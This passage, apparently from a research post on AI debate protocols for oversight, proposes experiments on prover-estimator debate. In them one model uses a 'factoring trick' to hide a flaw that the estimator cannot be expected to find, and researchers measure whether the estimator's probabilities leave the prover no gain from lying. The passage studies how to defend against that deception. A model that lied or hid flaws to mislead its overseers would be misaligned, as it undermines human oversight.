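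No one has published a test of FBS debate with language models. Bob only follows calculated odds, so how often a critic finds flaws would not affect the debate. An experiment would have to measure how often Alice can support a true claim with subclaims that stay within the fragility limit and that she can answer correctly.

Researchers could test prover-estimator debate on hidden flaws without waiting for a collection of real ones. They could let one model use the factoring trick on a number whose factors only the experimenters know. They should then measure whether Bob's probabilities leave Alice with nothing to gain by lying, rather than how often he finds the false claim, because he could not be expected to find it.
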